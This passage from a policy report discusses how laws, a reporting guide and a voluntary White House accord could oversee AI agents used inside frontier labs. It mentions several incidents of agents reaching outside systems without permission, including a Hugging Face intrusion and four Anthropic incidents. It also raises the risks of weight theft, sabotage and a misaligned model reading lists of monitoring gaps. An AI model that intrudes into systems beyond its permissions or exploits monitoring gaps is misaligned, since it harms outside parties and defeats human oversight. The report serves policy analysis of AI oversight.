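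The most detailed proposal is the 2026 guide by Delaney and colleagues, which gives companies a common format for the reports that the American and European rules call for. A developer would first ask whether an internal system poses more risk than its public models. A system could pose more risk because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in an unusual way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym would probably have counted as riskier because OpenAI had removed their usual filters.

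The developer would then check whether its previous safety argument still held. If it didn't, the developer would have to send the regulator an update within 14 days. A serious, unforeseen incident would also require a new argument. Otherwise, the developer would report every three months. Each report would include the strongest counterarguments to its conclusions and explain any missing evidence.

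Unlike the state laws, the guide specifically calls for information about agents' permissions, along with evidence about monitoring and security tests. But it treats adding a single tool as a minor change that doesn't by itself require a new assessment. That makes sense for a calculator, but much less for a tool that can contact the internet, as OpenAI's package service could. A better test would be whether a change lets an agent affect systems or people that it couldn't before.

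In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed broader legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier development. The outside evaluators would be the most useful of these measures for monitoring which systems agents can reach, because they could see a new connection before the next quarterly report. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

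### The case against wider duties

Writing reports takes time from people who could be testing or monitoring models. Internal models change often, and a separate assessment of every short-lived version would be expensive and quickly out of date. California's lawmakers deliberately kept SB 53 modest. A California State Assembly committee analysis described it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. But cost is a better reason to exempt small companies than large ones. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report only on the riskiest of a group of similar models and reuse recent test results.

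The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to public reporting. A list of which agents can reach which systems, and where their monitoring has gaps, would be very useful to a thief, and a misaligned model might read it too. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, California removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosures required by an earlier draft and made summaries of them confidential. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend a confidential annex for safeguards against human insiders.

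Outside researchers can't check a secret assessment. California's first annual report on incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. A regulator could publish what went wrong and how long detection took without revealing the route an agent used.

Badly designed rules could also slow safety tests. If giving a model to AISI or METR counted as a release, a lab would have to publish a transparency report by the time it shared the model. Testers might then have less time to find problems before customers got access. The exclusion for evaluations avoids this. But an evaluation can still harm people outside the test, so a reasonable rule would remove the exclusion for incidents that affect them and keep it for transparency reports.

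A duty to report every suspicious connection would overwhelm regulators with harmless cases. Anthropic's wider search for intrusions found only one serious incident for every 2.3 million records it flagged. Such a duty might also discourage labs from searching old records, since every discovery would create more work and possible legal trouble.

A narrower rule could require a report whenever a lab confirms that its model entered an outsider's system without permission, even if no one was injured. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four incidents would qualify, but a failed attempt inside a sealed test would not. Weight theft and serious sabotage inside the lab would each need a separate reporting trigger, since neither has to involve an outsider's system.

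### The voluntary American accord

The federal government has preferred agreements with companies to new legislation. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this preference for cooperation over regulation.

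The accord provides for four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. These measures can apply before any theft or public release, so they could cover agents inside a lab. But the commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

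Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check. Those standards could require tests of agents' network access as well as the security of weights, which would give auditors more concrete evidence than a company's description of its own safeguards.
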